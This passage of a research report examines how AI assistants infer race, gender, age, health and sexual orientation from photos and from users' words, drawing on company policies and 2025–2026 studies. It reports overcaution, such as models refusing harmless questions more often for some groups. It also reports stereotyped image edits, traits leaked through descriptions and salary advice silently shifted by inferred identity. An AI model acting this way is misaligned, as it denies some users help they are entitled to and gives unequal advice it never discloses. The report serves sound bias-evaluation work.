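In another passage, OpenAI told models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. It accepted that people would sometimes misuse harmless answers, but regarded this as misuse by the person, to be handled under its usage policies, rather than misbehaviour by the model. Its example was a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods. If OpenAI applied the same principle to photos, a model could describe a job applicant's appearance, and the employer would be responsible for sorting applicants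 by it.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise an update of 18 August, which added principles for teenagers, guidance on false or unsupported premises and a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The summary does not mention traits, but the guidance on premises could still matter when a user asks why the woman in a photo is so ill, since the question assumes an illness the photo may not show. The October revision added the guidance on memory and context described earlier.

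The lack of a specific rule in the Model Spec is open to interpretation. OpenAI says the document does not record every internal policy distinction, so the company may well have more detailed, unpublished instructions about faces. It also says the document aims to list all the high-level policies that matter for evaluating a model, so OpenAI probably sees trait inference as a detail of privacy or honesty rather than a high-level policy of its own.

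OpenAI says it publishes the Model Spec partly to let people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". The privacy rule does that poorly for questions about traits. If an assistant refuses to estimate a passer-by's age, the user cannot tell from the rule whether the model is following it or overreacting. If the assistant answers, the user cannot tell whether the rule allowed it.

### Anthropic and Google

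Anthropic's published instructions have dealt more clearly with identity than with traits. In 2024 it began to publish the system prompts for its Claude apps, the instructions it places before each conversation. In the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic told the model to act as if it were "completely face blind" and never to name a person from their face. A face-blind person can still see that a man is elderly or heavily built, so the instruction left open what the model might say about people's age or size.

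The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies mostly on general principles. It lists privacy among the many values Claude should weigh. Anthropic also tells Claude not to help businesses discriminate illegally against their users, but that rule doesn't protect a stranger in a photo. The absolute prohibitions are reserved for extreme cases, such as weapons capable of mass casualties, and none concerns inferring traits. Anthropic therefore leaves Claude to work out from the principles which traits to infer, and it could reasonably conclude that it should estimate a sitter's age in an old portrait but decline to guess whether a user's colleague is gay.

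Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes results for BBQ, a test for bias in text that OpenAI also used for o3. BBQ measures whether Claude fills gaps in a written passage with stereotypes, not how it treats faces.

Google's guidelines for the Gemini app list kinds of output to avoid, including dangerous instructions, harassment, discrimination and harmful factual errors, but have no heading for inferring personal traits. An answer that stereotyped someone by race could come under discrimination, and a false diagnosis might count as a harmful error, but a polite and accurate guess at a stranger's age fits neither. The 2025 model cards for Gemini 2.5 are no more specific. They report the safety of answers about images as one overall change from an earlier model, which doesn't show whether Gemini had become more or less willing to state someone's race.

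## What do assistants do when asked about a person in a photo?

Models from different companies respond differently when a user asks about a stranger in a photo. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused every direct question about race, gender, age and weight, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered nearly all of them. In another test, an OpenAI model and a Google model both refused to say whether a person was gay. Models can also reveal traits that they refuse to give when asked directly. Almost two in three of GPT-4o's general descriptions of photos did this. Most of the models tested are older than the ones people use today.

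### Race, gender, age and weight

*Safe-LLaVA* (Kim, Sirnam and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRISM, a test built from 2,200 photos of people. Each photo comes with five questions, covering age, gender, race, eye colour and weight, and a more insistent version of each question. Other AI models judge whether each reply is a refusal.

*Safe-LLaVA* (2026), the supplement to a later version of the paper, gives results for two commercial models. GPT-4o refused every question, whether plain or insistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 2.4% of the plain questions and 8.6% of the insistent ones. Pressure surprisingly made Gemini refuse more often, perhaps because insistent questions look more suspicious.

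These figures are averages over all five characteristics, but they are extreme enough to show roughly what happened with each. An average of 100% means the rate was 100% for every characteristic. An average of 2.4% means Gemini refused at most 12% of the plain questions about any one characteristic, even if all its refusals concerned that one.

In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) asked one question of the same kind about each of 400 photos, some of them from PRISM. They mainly wanted to alter photos so that models would reveal less about the people in them, but they also tested the unaltered versions. The table shows how often models refused plain questions about these unaltered photos. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL are open models, which anyone can download.

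| Model and test | Gender | Age | Race | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, PRISM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, PRISM | At most 12% | At most 12% | At most 12% | At most 12% |
| InternVL3, PRISM | 34.5% | 54.5% | 83.6% | 87.1% |
| InternVL3, PrivMark | 8.4% | 72.7% | 76.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, PrivMark | 7.5% | 5.2% | 15.6% | 15.5% |

InternVL3 refused questions about weight most often in both tests, followed by race, age and gender. Both groups of researchers asked what the person's weight was, and the model may have refused more because a photo rarely supports a figure in kilograms than because weight is a sensitive subject. A model could decline to give a figure and still describe the same person as heavily built. LLaVA-NeXT, another open model that Kim and colleagues tested, refused 88% of the plain questions about weight but almost none of the others. Neither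 group asked for an estimate of body fat.

Kim and colleagues also report that OpenAI's o3 refused questions about race and gender but answered ones about age and weight, though they give no rates. This finding helps interpret o3's system card, which no longer listed sensitive traits among the subjects OpenAI's models should refuse to discuss. OpenAI may have started to treat inferences about race and gender from photos as ungrounded, as it already did for voices, while allowing answers about age and weight, but uneven training could also have produced this pattern.

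Newer models will also estimate ages, at least if a developer tells them to. Ren and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 and models by Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI to reply with only a number, and got age estimates from them. GPT-4o's complete refusal is therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI's later models handle age.

A second test supports the finding that Google's models answer questions about gender. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), a Gemini model gave the expected gender for 96.7% of the people shown, so it refused at most 3.3% of the time. It also matched the expected skin tone for at least 78% of people in every skin-tone group. Naming a skin tone is closer to description than naming a race is, so this result does not show how the model would have answered a question about race.

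Some evidence suggests that models are especially cautious about race. In the study by Tsaprazlis and colleagues, race was the only attribute that models consistently marked as inferable less often than people did. Training that discourages models from discussing race could explain this. But the people often disagreed with each other about race, so the models were not departing from a settled view.

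### What counts as a refusal

PRISM and PrivMark define refusals differently. PRISM instructs its judges to count a vague reply such as "they look older" as an answer. Xing and colleagues count "cannot determine" as a refusal, along with replies that cite ethics or policy. Kim and colleagues found that many of InternVL3's apparent refusals were expressions of uncertainty, such as saying that a trait was hard to determine from the image.

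"I can't discuss someone's race" and "the photo doesn't show it" both leave the user without an answer, but the first describes a rule, while the second is a claim about the photo, and that claim may be false. Neither test counts hedged answers separately, so the results can't show whether a model gives the kind of qualified answer that OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to give about accents.

Measured refusal rates can also depend heavily on which model judges the responses. The *Safe-LLaVA* supplement tested several open models on 250 samples from PRISM after instructing them not to reveal private characteristics. Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate on plain questions about weight was 29% with GPT as the judge and 92% with Gemini. For race, the rates were 2% and 24%. Small differences between models in tests like these therefore mean little, although a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash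 is much harder to attribute to the judge.

The researchers' instruction to keep such information private had only a limited effect. Even by Gemini's count, Qwen2.5-VL refused only about a quarter of the plain questions after receiving it. A company building a product on an open model could not rely on one line of instructions to stop the model from answering.

### Questions about sexual orientation

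In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) studied both the text and the images that models generate about sexual orientation. Physiognomy is the discredited practice of judging character from faces. They used Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, and ran their main experiments between 15 December 2025 and 5 January 2026. All the faces in these experiments were AI-generated, because the researchers objected on ethical grounds to altering photos of real people in this way.

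The questions used a random sample of 150 faces. When shown one face and asked whether the person was gay or straight, both models consistently refused. The usual explanation was that nobody can determine sexual orientation from appearance. When shown two faces and asked who was more likely to be gay, the Gemini model refused 92% of the time and the OpenAI model 91%.

The question about two people may be harder to refuse because it asks only for a comparison. Someone who thinks a face cannot establish a person's orientation might still think a weak clue makes one person slightly more likely to be gay than another. The faces did not belong to real people, so the few answers the models gave could not be right or wrong.

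A refusal can also reveal what the model would have answered. In one reply that Datta and colleagues list as a refusal, the model wrote that it was impossible to tell, but added that the second image "exhibits some features often associated with the LGBTQ community". From this, the user learns which of the two people the model associates with being gay. If the photos showed the user's colleagues, the reply could do much the same harm as an answer.

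### Making a face look gay or straight

The same models complied much more often with requests to depict sexual orientation in a picture. Datta and colleagues took 1,002 AI-generated faces, 334 from each of three collections. They asked each model to edit every face eight times, once for each combination of Hispanic, Asian, Black or White with gay or straight. The requests ruled out flags and symbols. They also ruled out extra people, because in a pilot the models had sometimes added a romantic partner to signal orientation.

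| Collection of faces | OpenAI model: refused | Gemini model: refused |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Face | 29.9% | 0.07% |
| HyperFace | 24.4% | 0.11% |
| MSFake | 16.6% | 0% |

A stereotyped picture of a gay person shows that the model associates certain looks with gay people. Drawing one differs from inferring a trait, because the picture gives no information about whether any real person is gay. A model that replies that orientation has no reliable visible signs, but draws visible signs on request, is not applying one consistent principle.

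The OpenAI model refused requests with the word "gay" more often than requests with "straight", and requests with "Asian" or "Hispanic" more often than those with "Black" or "White". Every request specified both a race and an orientation, so the overall refusal rate does not show which one led to a refusal. Datta and colleagues quote some refusals that give both as reasons. Those refusals are hard to reconcile with the policy Joanne Jang described in March 2025, under which OpenAI wanted its image generator to stop refusing requests such as making a person's eyes look more Asian.

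### The repeated-query test

Datta and colleagues also sent requests five times with the same face and wording. The Gemini model was consistent, but the OpenAI model sometimes refused a request on one attempt and complied on another.

Models usually choose their output partly at random, so a model may refuse a borderline request on one try and answer it on another. This makes a refusal a much weaker safeguard. If a model refuses a request half the time and each attempt is independent, it has a 1 in 32 chance of refusing five times in a row. The refusal rates in the table count only requests that the model refused on all five tries, so a user who tried only once may have been refused more often than the table suggests.

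Because of this instability, a single refusal shows very little. Someone who posts a screenshot of an assistant refusing to discuss a person's race might have received an answer by asking again a minute later. A researcher who asks each question once can still estimate an average refusal rate from hundreds of photos.

### The classifier test

A model could comply with these requests without using stereotypes if its "gay" and "straight" versions did not differ systematically. Datta and colleagues tested for such differences by training image classifiers to tell the versions apart. If there were none, the classifiers would be right about half the time.

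The researchers first checked the method by randomly splitting the "gay" images into two batches and doing the same with the "straight" images. The classifiers distinguished batches of the same kind with only 50–53% accuracy, about chance. They distinguished "gay" from "straight" images with 83–84% accuracy for the Gemini model and 87–88% for the OpenAI model.

Accuracy was still 85% after the researchers cropped the pictures to the face, so backgrounds do not explain the result. Facial expressions explain part of it. In a small set of images from the OpenAI model, the shape of the mouth differed between the "gay" and "straight" versions, and accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers kept only faces with fairly neutral expressions.

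The classifiers' accuracy is not evidence about whether real faces reveal sexual orientation, because the classifiers only had to recognise which instruction an image model had received. They succeeded because the models applied their stereotypes so consistently. Wang and Kosinski's classifier, by contrast, had to predict the gender of the partners that real people were seeking on a dating site.

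### Real faces, newer models and apps

Using synthetic faces limits what the study can show about real photos. Datta and colleagues repeated the editing requests on photos of 100 real people. The Gemini model refused 2.75% of these requests and the OpenAI model refused 21.25%, both close to the rates for synthetic faces. The researchers did not describe a similar check for the questions about who was gay.

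The choice of models also limits the findings. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini is a smaller version of its image model, and both companies have since released stronger systems. Datta and colleagues informally repeated some of the editing requests as late as 31 August 2026 and saw similar patterns, but they used the same models. They expect that later versions may no longer show the problem, because companies tend to fix published failures.

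How a user reaches a model can matter as much as the model's version. On 16 March 2026, the web version of Gemini still carried out these editing requests, but OpenAI's web version did not. Because an app can add its own instructions and filters, the refusal rates for the OpenAI model may make ChatGPT look more permissive than it was. Another company might instruct the model in its app to be more helpful about photos, which could make the app more permissive than the model's refusal rates suggest.

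### Refusals that depend on who is in the photo

Some models refuse the same question more often for one group of people than for another. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked models ten neutral questions about ten AI-generated images for each of five racial or ethnic groups, repeating every question ten times. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model, refused 65% of the questions about images of Asian people, which other models answered normally. Across models and groups, refusal rates ranged from 0% to 65%. Refusals were also uneven with real photos.

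Datta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked for faces that looked as if the person had a criminal record. With their first wording, the OpenAI model refused 79% of these requests for Black faces, but 17% of requests for faces of Black people without a criminal record. Refusing to draw a racist stereotype is reasonable, but a model that has learned to be careful about a group may also refuse harmless questions about its members. A blind user with Asian relatives would then get less help with family photos than other people.

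### Judging jobs and character

Researchers have tested questions about occupation and personality more widely than questions about health or orientation. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, randomly sampled 300 prompts from each of four existing social bias tests. The prompts ask, for example, whether a person is a CEO or a secretary, or which of several people is more intelligent. They read the replies themselves and counted a reply as a refusal if they could not use it to compare groups.

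| Test | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBBench | 83% | 100% | 90% |
| ModScan | 49% | 98% | 94% |
| VLA-gender | 97% | 98% | 90% |
| Pairs | 52% | 81% | 35% |

Most of these questions resemble what OpenAI calls ungrounded inference. OpenAI's main system cards have not included scores for this since April 2025. In these tests, GPT-5, released in August 2025, still refused many such requests. Its refusal rates on ModScan and Pairs are far below the scores OpenAI published for o3, but OpenAI used different questions. A uniform or a tool in someone's hand can be fair evidence of their job, so not every answer is a failure.

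Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than GPT-5 on all four tests, but this doesn't show that it would refuse to estimate somebody's age or weight. A model can refuse to say who looks more intelligent, which many people would find an insulting question, and still answer a more ordinary one about how old someone looks.

### Descriptions that nobody asked to include a trait

Asking for a description is the most common indirect way to learn about a person in a photo. PRISM includes three requests of this kind for each picture, such as asking the assistant to explain the image in detail or describe everyone in it. Only 36% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 5% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's mentioned none of the five characteristics. On average, GPT-4o's descriptions mentioned about one of the five, and Gemini's about two.

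The supplement does not break these figures down by characteristic, but the results for open models suggest which characteristics come up most. GPT classified 57% of InternVL3's descriptions as revealing gender and 41% as revealing age, but only 5% as revealing race and fewer than 1% as revealing weight. Xing and colleagues point out that gender is hard to leave out because words like "he", "she", "man" and "woman" state it.

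Kim and colleagues call all of this leakage, which is too harsh a term for some uses. An app for blind people would be much less helpful if it could say only that "a person" was at the door. Still, GPT-4o was inconsistent, because it refused every direct question about gender and age but probably volunteered both quite often when it described people. If the refusals are meant to protect the people in photos, they achieve little, because anyone can get the same information from a description.

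Photo quality can affect how much a description reveals. When Xing and colleagues added faint random noise to their photos as a control, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's descriptions contained 21% fewer words about the five characteristics and GPT-4o's contained 13% fewer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed. The figures also confirm that Claude mentioned some of these characteristics without being asked about them directly, but they don't show which ones.

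### Stories and character sketches

A model can use a trait without stating it. Datta and colleagues gave the edited faces back to the models, without saying how they had been edited, and asked for a short sketch of each person as a character in a novel. Across 28,472 sketches, the models more often gave jobs in fashion and theatre to characters based on faces from the "gay" set, and contact sports to those from the "straight" set. They also gave characters from the "Asian" set surnames such as Chen and Tanaka, and those from the "Hispanic" set surnames such as Torres and Ramirez.

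The surnames in the sketches show that the models had inferred race, and the jobs show that the stereotypes from the first step were still present in the second. Although a fictional sketch is not a claim about anybody, a user could often work out from the name what race a model would assign to a face.

Hirota and colleagues attached a photo of a face as if it were the user's own picture and asked for a story about an imaginary person, a task unrelated to the photo. No model refused in a sample of 300 prompts. Photos of men led to more stories about mechanics, and photos of women led to more about nurses. Health workers appeared more often with photos of Black people, and lawyers with photos of White people.

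The researchers scored the difference between groups from 0 (no difference) to 100. For gender, GPT-5 scored 14.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.6 and GPT-4o 26.3, while the worst open model scored 48. Two batches of stories would differ a little by chance even if the photos had no effect, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than as exact measures of bias. A user sees no refusal or stated guess to object to, and would have to compare stories with other users to notice the pattern.

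### Health from visible signs

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* warns people not to use the feature for medical advice and says it is unsuitable for specialised images such as CT scans. The page lists other limitations, including rotated text and chess positions, but does not mention age, race or any other personal trait. It also does not specify whether ChatGPT should comment on a stranger's rash.

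Models answer some medical questions about a person's appearance. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* describes a test on alopecia areata, a disease that makes hair fall out in patches. Researchers gave GPT-4o (20 November 2024 version) four photos of each patient's scalp and asked what percentage of the hair was missing in each view. The model produced scores for 102 of 104 sets of photos.

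This is good evidence that GPT-4o would measure a visible sign, but weak evidence that it would infer an illness. The researchers already knew which disease they were studying. They also used GPT-4o through their hospital's access to Microsoft's Azure service, with detailed instructions and redacted photos. A ChatGPT user who uploaded a photo of a balding colleague and asked what was wrong with him might have received a very different reply.

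Khazaie and colleagues found that models often inferred illness from faces that could not support the conclusion, which suggests that many models have no firm rule against it. Their questions do not show what models do when the evidence is good, as with the insulin pump in the market photo. A better test, which none of these studies includes, would use photos of devices, rashes and walking aids. It would record separately whether the assistant names the object or sign, whether it also names an illness, and whether its answer changes if the user says they are the person in the photo.

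### Behaviour by trait and product

The table shows how models responded to direct questions. "Untested" means that none of these studies covers the case. The table has no "hedged" entries because the studies did not count hedged answers separately. The studies tested particular models, and apps built on those models may behave differently. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude, Llama and Grok were all told to reply with only a number when asked about age.

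| Trait | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) | Anthropic (Claude) | Meta (Meta AI) | xAI (Grok) | Microsoft (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Refused: GPT-4o, o3 | Answered: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Gender | Refused: GPT-4o, o3 | Answered: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Age | Refused: GPT-4o. Answered: o3, GPT-5.2 | Answered: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | Answered: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answered: Llama 4 Maverick | Answered: Grok 4.1 Fast | Untested |
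| Body size | Refused: GPT-4o. Answered: o3 | Answered: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Health | Answered: GPT-4o, on extent of hair loss only | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Sexual orientation | Refused: model in Datta and colleagues' test | Refused: model in Datta and colleagues' test | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

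## What do assistants infer from a user's own words?

Models are poor at inferring a user's personal traits from ordinary conversation. In 2026 tests, GPT-5.2 almost never identified Black users as Black from their earlier chats, and another recent model guessed people's age and ethnicity less accurately than if it had always named the largest group. Yet models' answers change with a user's name, dialect or choice of subject. The average differences between groups are mostly small, and some arise without the model guessing anything about the user.

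A user can ask an assistant to guess something about them, such as how old they sound, or paste in someone else's letter or essay and ask about its author. In both cases, the user can read the answer and dispute it. But an assistant can also adapt its advice to a trait that nobody mentioned, without saying so.

### Guesses about the user

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how assistants answer "what race am I?" The researchers gave three models short requests for advice and had them label the user as Black, White or unknown. Some requests contained a clue that the user was Black: a first name, an earlier conversation, a plain statement of race, or wording in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. The table shows how often two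 of the models then answered "Black".

| Clue that the user is Black | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| First name | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The ranges for names come from three name lists. Low figures are not necessarily failures, because a name or a few words of dialect can't establish anyone's race. How a model labels users who give no such clues may matter more. GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown" for these users, while Llama 3.1 and a third model, OLMo 2, labelled nearly all of them White.

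The models could decline easily because "unknown" was one of the options. The test doesn't show whether ChatGPT would refuse, hedge or answer if a user asked for a guess in an ordinary chat.

Assistants can also guess wrong because of arithmetic errors. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that OLMo and Llama miscalculated the birth years of child users, which made the children look like teenagers.

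### Guesses about somebody else's writing

Language models can match careful readers at profiling people from their Reddit posts, but a single conversation gives them much less information. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 real conversations between various models and people in 75 countries who had reported their own characteristics. This PRISM is unrelated to the photo test of the same name. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to pick one option for each of seven characteristics of the user.

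The scores below are in effect the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows the score a program would get by always naming the largest group.

| Characteristic | Kimi K2.6 | Always the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Age group | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |

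Kimi did better than the simple program only on gender and English proficiency. It guessed too often that people were male, aged 18 to 34 or native speakers. The researchers switched off its thinking mode to save money, so it might do better with that mode on. But they also chose the easier of their two collections, in which people could pick their own topics.

Kimi answered for 93% of the conversations. Those it refused were generally about controversial topics, so the topic seems to have triggered the refusals more than the request to guess a stranger's religion or ethnicity.

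OpenAI's definition of ungrounded inference could cover guesses based on a user's own words, since it mentions text as well as images. But both examples in the o3 system card concern a picture of a person, so they don't settle what a model should do when a user pastes a letter and asks whether its author is gay.

### Changing only one clue

Researchers can study silent adaptation by asking a model the same question many times and changing only what the question suggests about the user. Tonneau and colleagues built 14.8 million prompts this way from 501 questions about health, salaries and law. In a typical question, the user asks whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss. They chose questions whose correct answer does not depend on race or gender, so they could count any difference between groups as bias.

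For each prompt, the researchers measured how far a clue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without the clue. They then compared these effects across prompts, where a correlation of 1 means that two clues had the same pattern of effects. The kind of clue mattered more than the race it pointed to. The correlation was about 0.98 between Black and White users with the same kind of clue, but about 0.66 between different kinds of clue for the same group.

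Different kinds of clue could reverse the result. In eight of the study's nine combinations of model and subject, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers with one kind of clue, and White users with another. The results for gender also reversed in eight of the nine. A researcher who relied on one kind of clue would have contradicted the results from most of the other kinds about a third of the time for race and a quarter of the time for gender. A claim that a model "favours" a group is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of clue revealed the user's identity.

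The effect still appears in GPT-5.2, a newer commercial model, at least for pay. Its recommended salary for the same job differed by $1,239 depending on whether it labelled the user Black or White. The difference was smaller when users were grouped by the race the clue was meant to suggest. GPT-5.2's label made no measurable difference to its answers to health and legal questions. Tonneau and colleagues used OpenAI's developer interface and allowed the model to answer only with a number or a yes or no, so the differences may be larger or smaller in the full answers people get in ChatGPT.

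OLMo 2 never labelled a user Black because of dialect, but its answers changed more with dialect than those of either other model, by 4% to 8% depending on the subject. It may have responded to the grammar or reading level of the request. Training a model not to infer race would not prevent this, because it can happen without any inference about race.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) also found that the results depended on the type of clue. Plain statements of a trait produced larger differences between groups than names or chat histories did. The study collected over ten million responses from seven models and included age as well as race and gender. Its only proprietary model was GPT-4o mini, which is now old.

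### Real conversations and their topics

An earlier study suggested that silent adaptation was much more serious. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B on questions about medicine, law, benefits, politics and pay, each preceded by a real conversation from the PRISM dataset. In some subjects, the models responded differently to Black and White users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. They also recommended lower salaries to non-White users and gave older users more conservative answers to factual questions about politics.

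Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated this work with three other models and measured the size of the differences. Where groups differed significantly in recommended salary, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. The most distant groups received different answers to at most 2.5 out of 50 yes-or-no questions.

The two sets of results are compatible. Kearney and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to "yes" and "no". If a user's history lowers the probability of "yes" from 70% to 66%, their method can detect the change even though "yes" is still the more likely answer. They also selected the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain, where a small influence has the most effect. Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded the models' actual answers, which are closer to what a user sees.

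The newest of the three models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, showed the most significant differences between groups. The effect was small in all three, but these results show no sign that it disappears in newer models.

Individual conversations affected salary recommendations far more than group membership did. Recommendations could differ by up to $20,000 between two conversation histories, and topic was the best predictor. A history about luxury travel raised the recommendation, while one about budgeting or job hunting lowered it. With Google's open model Gemma 3, recommendations for two users who had discussed different topics differed by $1,678 on average if the users belonged to the same group, and by $1,681 if they did not. The gap fell to about $1,500 when they had discussed the same topic.

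However, conversation topics differ between groups and affect the answers users get. Younger people in PRISM talked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. Women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and those conversations led to more liberal answers about politics. A group can therefore get different advice even if the model has not inferred who belongs to it. The salary difference is also hard to justify, because asking for help with a job search does not lower an applicant's market value.

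Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried telling the models not to base advice on any characteristics of the user. This helped only with the political questions.

### Hobbies, food and films

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested clues such as a hobby, a dish or a cultural reference. They used GPT-4o to write sets of conversations that differed only in these details and never named a group. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. They ran 50 sets for each of nine groups on five open models.

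Clues that pointed to a Black user or to a child changed the recommendations of all five models, but clues that pointed to a White user did not significantly change any model's recommendations. One possible explanation is that the models assume a White user by default, so their ordinary recommendations already suit that user. Llama 3.1 similarly labelled users as White when they gave no clues to their race.

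Some shifts are reasonable. A user who asks about playground games may well be a child, so suggesting children's films is sensible. It is harder to justify steering someone towards films about Black characters because they mentioned Kwanzaa, when they might have wanted a thriller.

When a conversation contained clues about two traits, such as race and age, the combined shift was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. Simply adding up the results of single-trait tests therefore doesn't accurately predict how a model will treat a particular person.

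These effects may be larger than in real chats, because GPT-4o wrote every clue to fit a known association and placed one in each of the user's turns. The five models are also much smaller than the ones behind the main assistants.

### Reading a model's internal estimate

A model might estimate a user's age without stating it. Researchers look for such estimates with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a trait from the numbers a model computes while it processes a conversation.

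*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes the best-known attempt to detect what a model infers about its user. The researchers used thousands of artificial conversations to train probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes were right at least 94% of the time when they read the model's state after a question about the user. The researchers took this as evidence that the model builds an internal representation of its user.

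*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) challenges that conclusion by comparing the probes with a simple program that counted words and short strings of letters, without using a language model.

| Attribute | Probe's accuracy | Word-counting program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

The artificial users' wording revealed their traits so clearly that any competent classifier could have identified them. The model may still form an internal representation of its user, but these scores can't show that it does. A better test would use conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the user's traits.

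Real conversations are closer to that, and probes do much worse on them. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. The best scores were around 40 out of 100 with all the groups included, and around 70 with only two equally large groups, where guessing would give about 50. The models' internal numbers contain some information about who the user is, but not a clear record.

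*Reading Between the Prompts* trained its probes only on introductions in which users stated their group. The concern was that a probe trained on subtler clues might learn to detect a stereotyped topic instead of the model's assumption about the user.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Yan and colleagues measured how a model's internal state differed between a conversation with clues and a matched neutral one. The size of this difference correlated with how far the film recommendations shifted, at up to 0.87. In three of the models, they then removed the difference while the model was writing its answer, which could suppress the shift. Removing the difference often worked better than instructing the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped.

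This is the strongest evidence that something inside the model drives the adaptation, but it is weaker evidence that the model has inferred a trait, because the two conversations differ in content as well as in what they suggest about the user. Yan and colleagues might have removed a representation of "this user is Black" or just of "this conversation mentioned Kwanzaa".

### OpenAI's test with names

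OpenAI tests what it calls first-person fairness by comparing replies to users with male and female names. A user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as asking for a fairy tale. GPT-4o rates any harmful stereotypes in the differences between the replies. OpenAI reports that these ratings were consistent with people's ratings.

OpenAI divides the test's raw score by ten before publishing it, to estimate how a model behaves in typical use. For the test, it picked more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias, and it considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests. In April 2025, the published scores were 0.006 for o3, 0.007 for o4-mini and 0.004 for the older o1, where 0 would mean no difference. Before the division by ten, o3's score would be about 0.06.

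Dividing by ten assumes that the prompts are equally hard for every model. OpenAI selected them for GPT-4o mini's weaknesses, so a newer model could do well on them and still have weaknesses elsewhere.

OpenAI has since renamed the measure but describes it in nearly the same words. In April 2026, it reported that GPT-5.5 performed on par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This suggests that the remaining bias held roughly steady over several releases rather than continuing to fall. OpenAI presented the results for GPT-5.6 in a chart that July.

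The test is useful because it covers open-ended replies, which the studies of salaries and yes-or-no answers leave out. But it records only harmful stereotypes. If a model guessed that Ashley was a woman and chose a heroine for her fairy tale, the test might not count the difference. Names are also a weak clue. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, names barely separated Black and White users, while dialect and plain statements often did, so a model could pass a test with names and still treat people differently because of how they write.

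OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that not all users give their name and that other information probably matters too. The original research behind the test also covered four racial and ethnic groups, but the version in the recent system cards leaves them out.

Other companies' models are harder to compare. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) ranked models by how much bias they showed on questions about sex, race and religion. GPT-5 showed the least, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

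### When memory states the trait

A memory feature can turn a weak clue into a plain statement. Tonneau and colleagues wrote some of their clues as saved notes, such as one saying the user is a Black male. GPT-5.2 recognised Black users almost every time from such notes, but hardly ever from the conversations. Models also treated Black and White users less alike when a note stated their race. The correlation between the answers given to the two groups fell from about 0.99 with names or chat histories to about 0.89 with such notes.

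The inferences a product saves may matter more than those the model can make from any one message. Suppose a user asks a few questions about joint pain, and the assistant wrongly guesses that they are elderly and saves "user is over 70". In the next conversation, the model reads this as a fact, with no sign that it was a guess unless the product records where the note came from.

A cautious design would save only what users have said about themselves, or label its guesses as such and let users correct them. The GDPR is another reason for caution, since a saved guess about someone's health or sexual orientation may count as sensitive data even if the guess is wrong.

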